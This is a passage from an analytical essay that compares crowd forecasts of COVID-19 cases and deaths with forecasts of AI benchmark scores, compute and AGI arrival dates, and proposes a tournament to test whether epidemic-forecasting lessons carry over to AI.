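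Computing power therefore looks too unstable, at least over the past three years, to predict AI capabilities the way reported cases predicted deaths. It might do better over a few months, within one company and one generation of training methods.

### How to test the hypothesis

A tournament like the one proposed earlier could ask the same people both kinds of question at the same time. Every month, they would forecast the power in use at named data centres, companies' total revenue, and the best published scores on benchmarks with a fixed spending limit. The organisers would enter both the trend extrapolation and a model built on the best available indicator for each quantity.

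If the hypothesis is right, the crowd's relative score should be better on benchmarks than on data-centre power, and better in months when a company announces a pause or cancels a release. If the crowd does equally well on both kinds of question, or gains nothing in those months, the comparison with cases and deaths is probably wrong for AI. Asking participants what news they used would provide the evidence that the epidemic studies lacked.

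If the crowd were really closer on 65% of benchmark questions, the tournament would need about 85 independent questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Two questions would not count as independent if the same new model could raise the scores in both.

### How different the settings are

The table compares the COVID-19 studies with short-range AI forecasts and with forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people.

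| | COVID-19 cases and deaths | AI benchmark scores | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One to four weeks | Usually months to a year or more | Years to decades |
| Number of outcomes | 42 for cases at each horizon in Germany and Poland, many of them linked | Five in the 2025 survey, closely linked | One, not yet resolved |
| Feedback | Every week | When a new model comes out or a question closes | None yet |
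| Stability of the measure | Fairly stable, though testing and reporting changed | Organisers correct or replace benchmarks, and top scores run out of room | No agreed definition |
| Quality of the rival model | Combined work of several teams | A fitted curve, often from one team | Simulations with a poorly measured feedback between AI and research |

The weak rivals make a crowd's victory on AI easier to achieve and less informative, like the mpox crowd's win over three simple models.

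The difference in feedback may matter more for accuracy. A COVID-19 forecaster who was too confident could find out within a week and widen her next interval, although the German and Polish crowd stayed overconfident. Someone who answers a yearly AI survey gets this feedback only once a year, and by then the benchmark may no longer be in use.

### Dates for AGI

Half the respondents in the AI Digest survey expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Good scores on four-week epidemic forecasts do not support these dates. The epidemic crowds started from last week's count and adjusted it for the near future, and even then their errors on cases grew quickly with each week ahead. Forecasters of AGI have no current count to adjust and no record of earlier forecasts with known outcomes.

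Short-range accuracy also can't distinguish between very different dates for AGI. Suppose AGI requires ten more doublings of the time horizon, though nobody knows that ten would be enough. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would arrive in about two and a half years, and with 196 days, in almost five and a half. After four weeks, the horizons predicted by the two trends would differ by only 13%, far less than the error in METR's measurements.

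A year of AI forecasts in the AI Digest survey did not clearly favor either view of when machines will outperform workers. People who expected this after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A long horizon doesn't by itself make an outcome impossible to predict. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could say with near certainty whether AI will have taken most jobs by 2050, whereas nobody could do the same for a football match. That may be true of an ideal forecaster, but it doesn't show that existing crowds understand AI and economics that well. Accurately predicting next month's hospital admissions or next year's benchmark scores wouldn't show it either.

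Some of the disagreement about AGI is over how strongly a high benchmark score indicates the ability to do real work. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly on this question, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.
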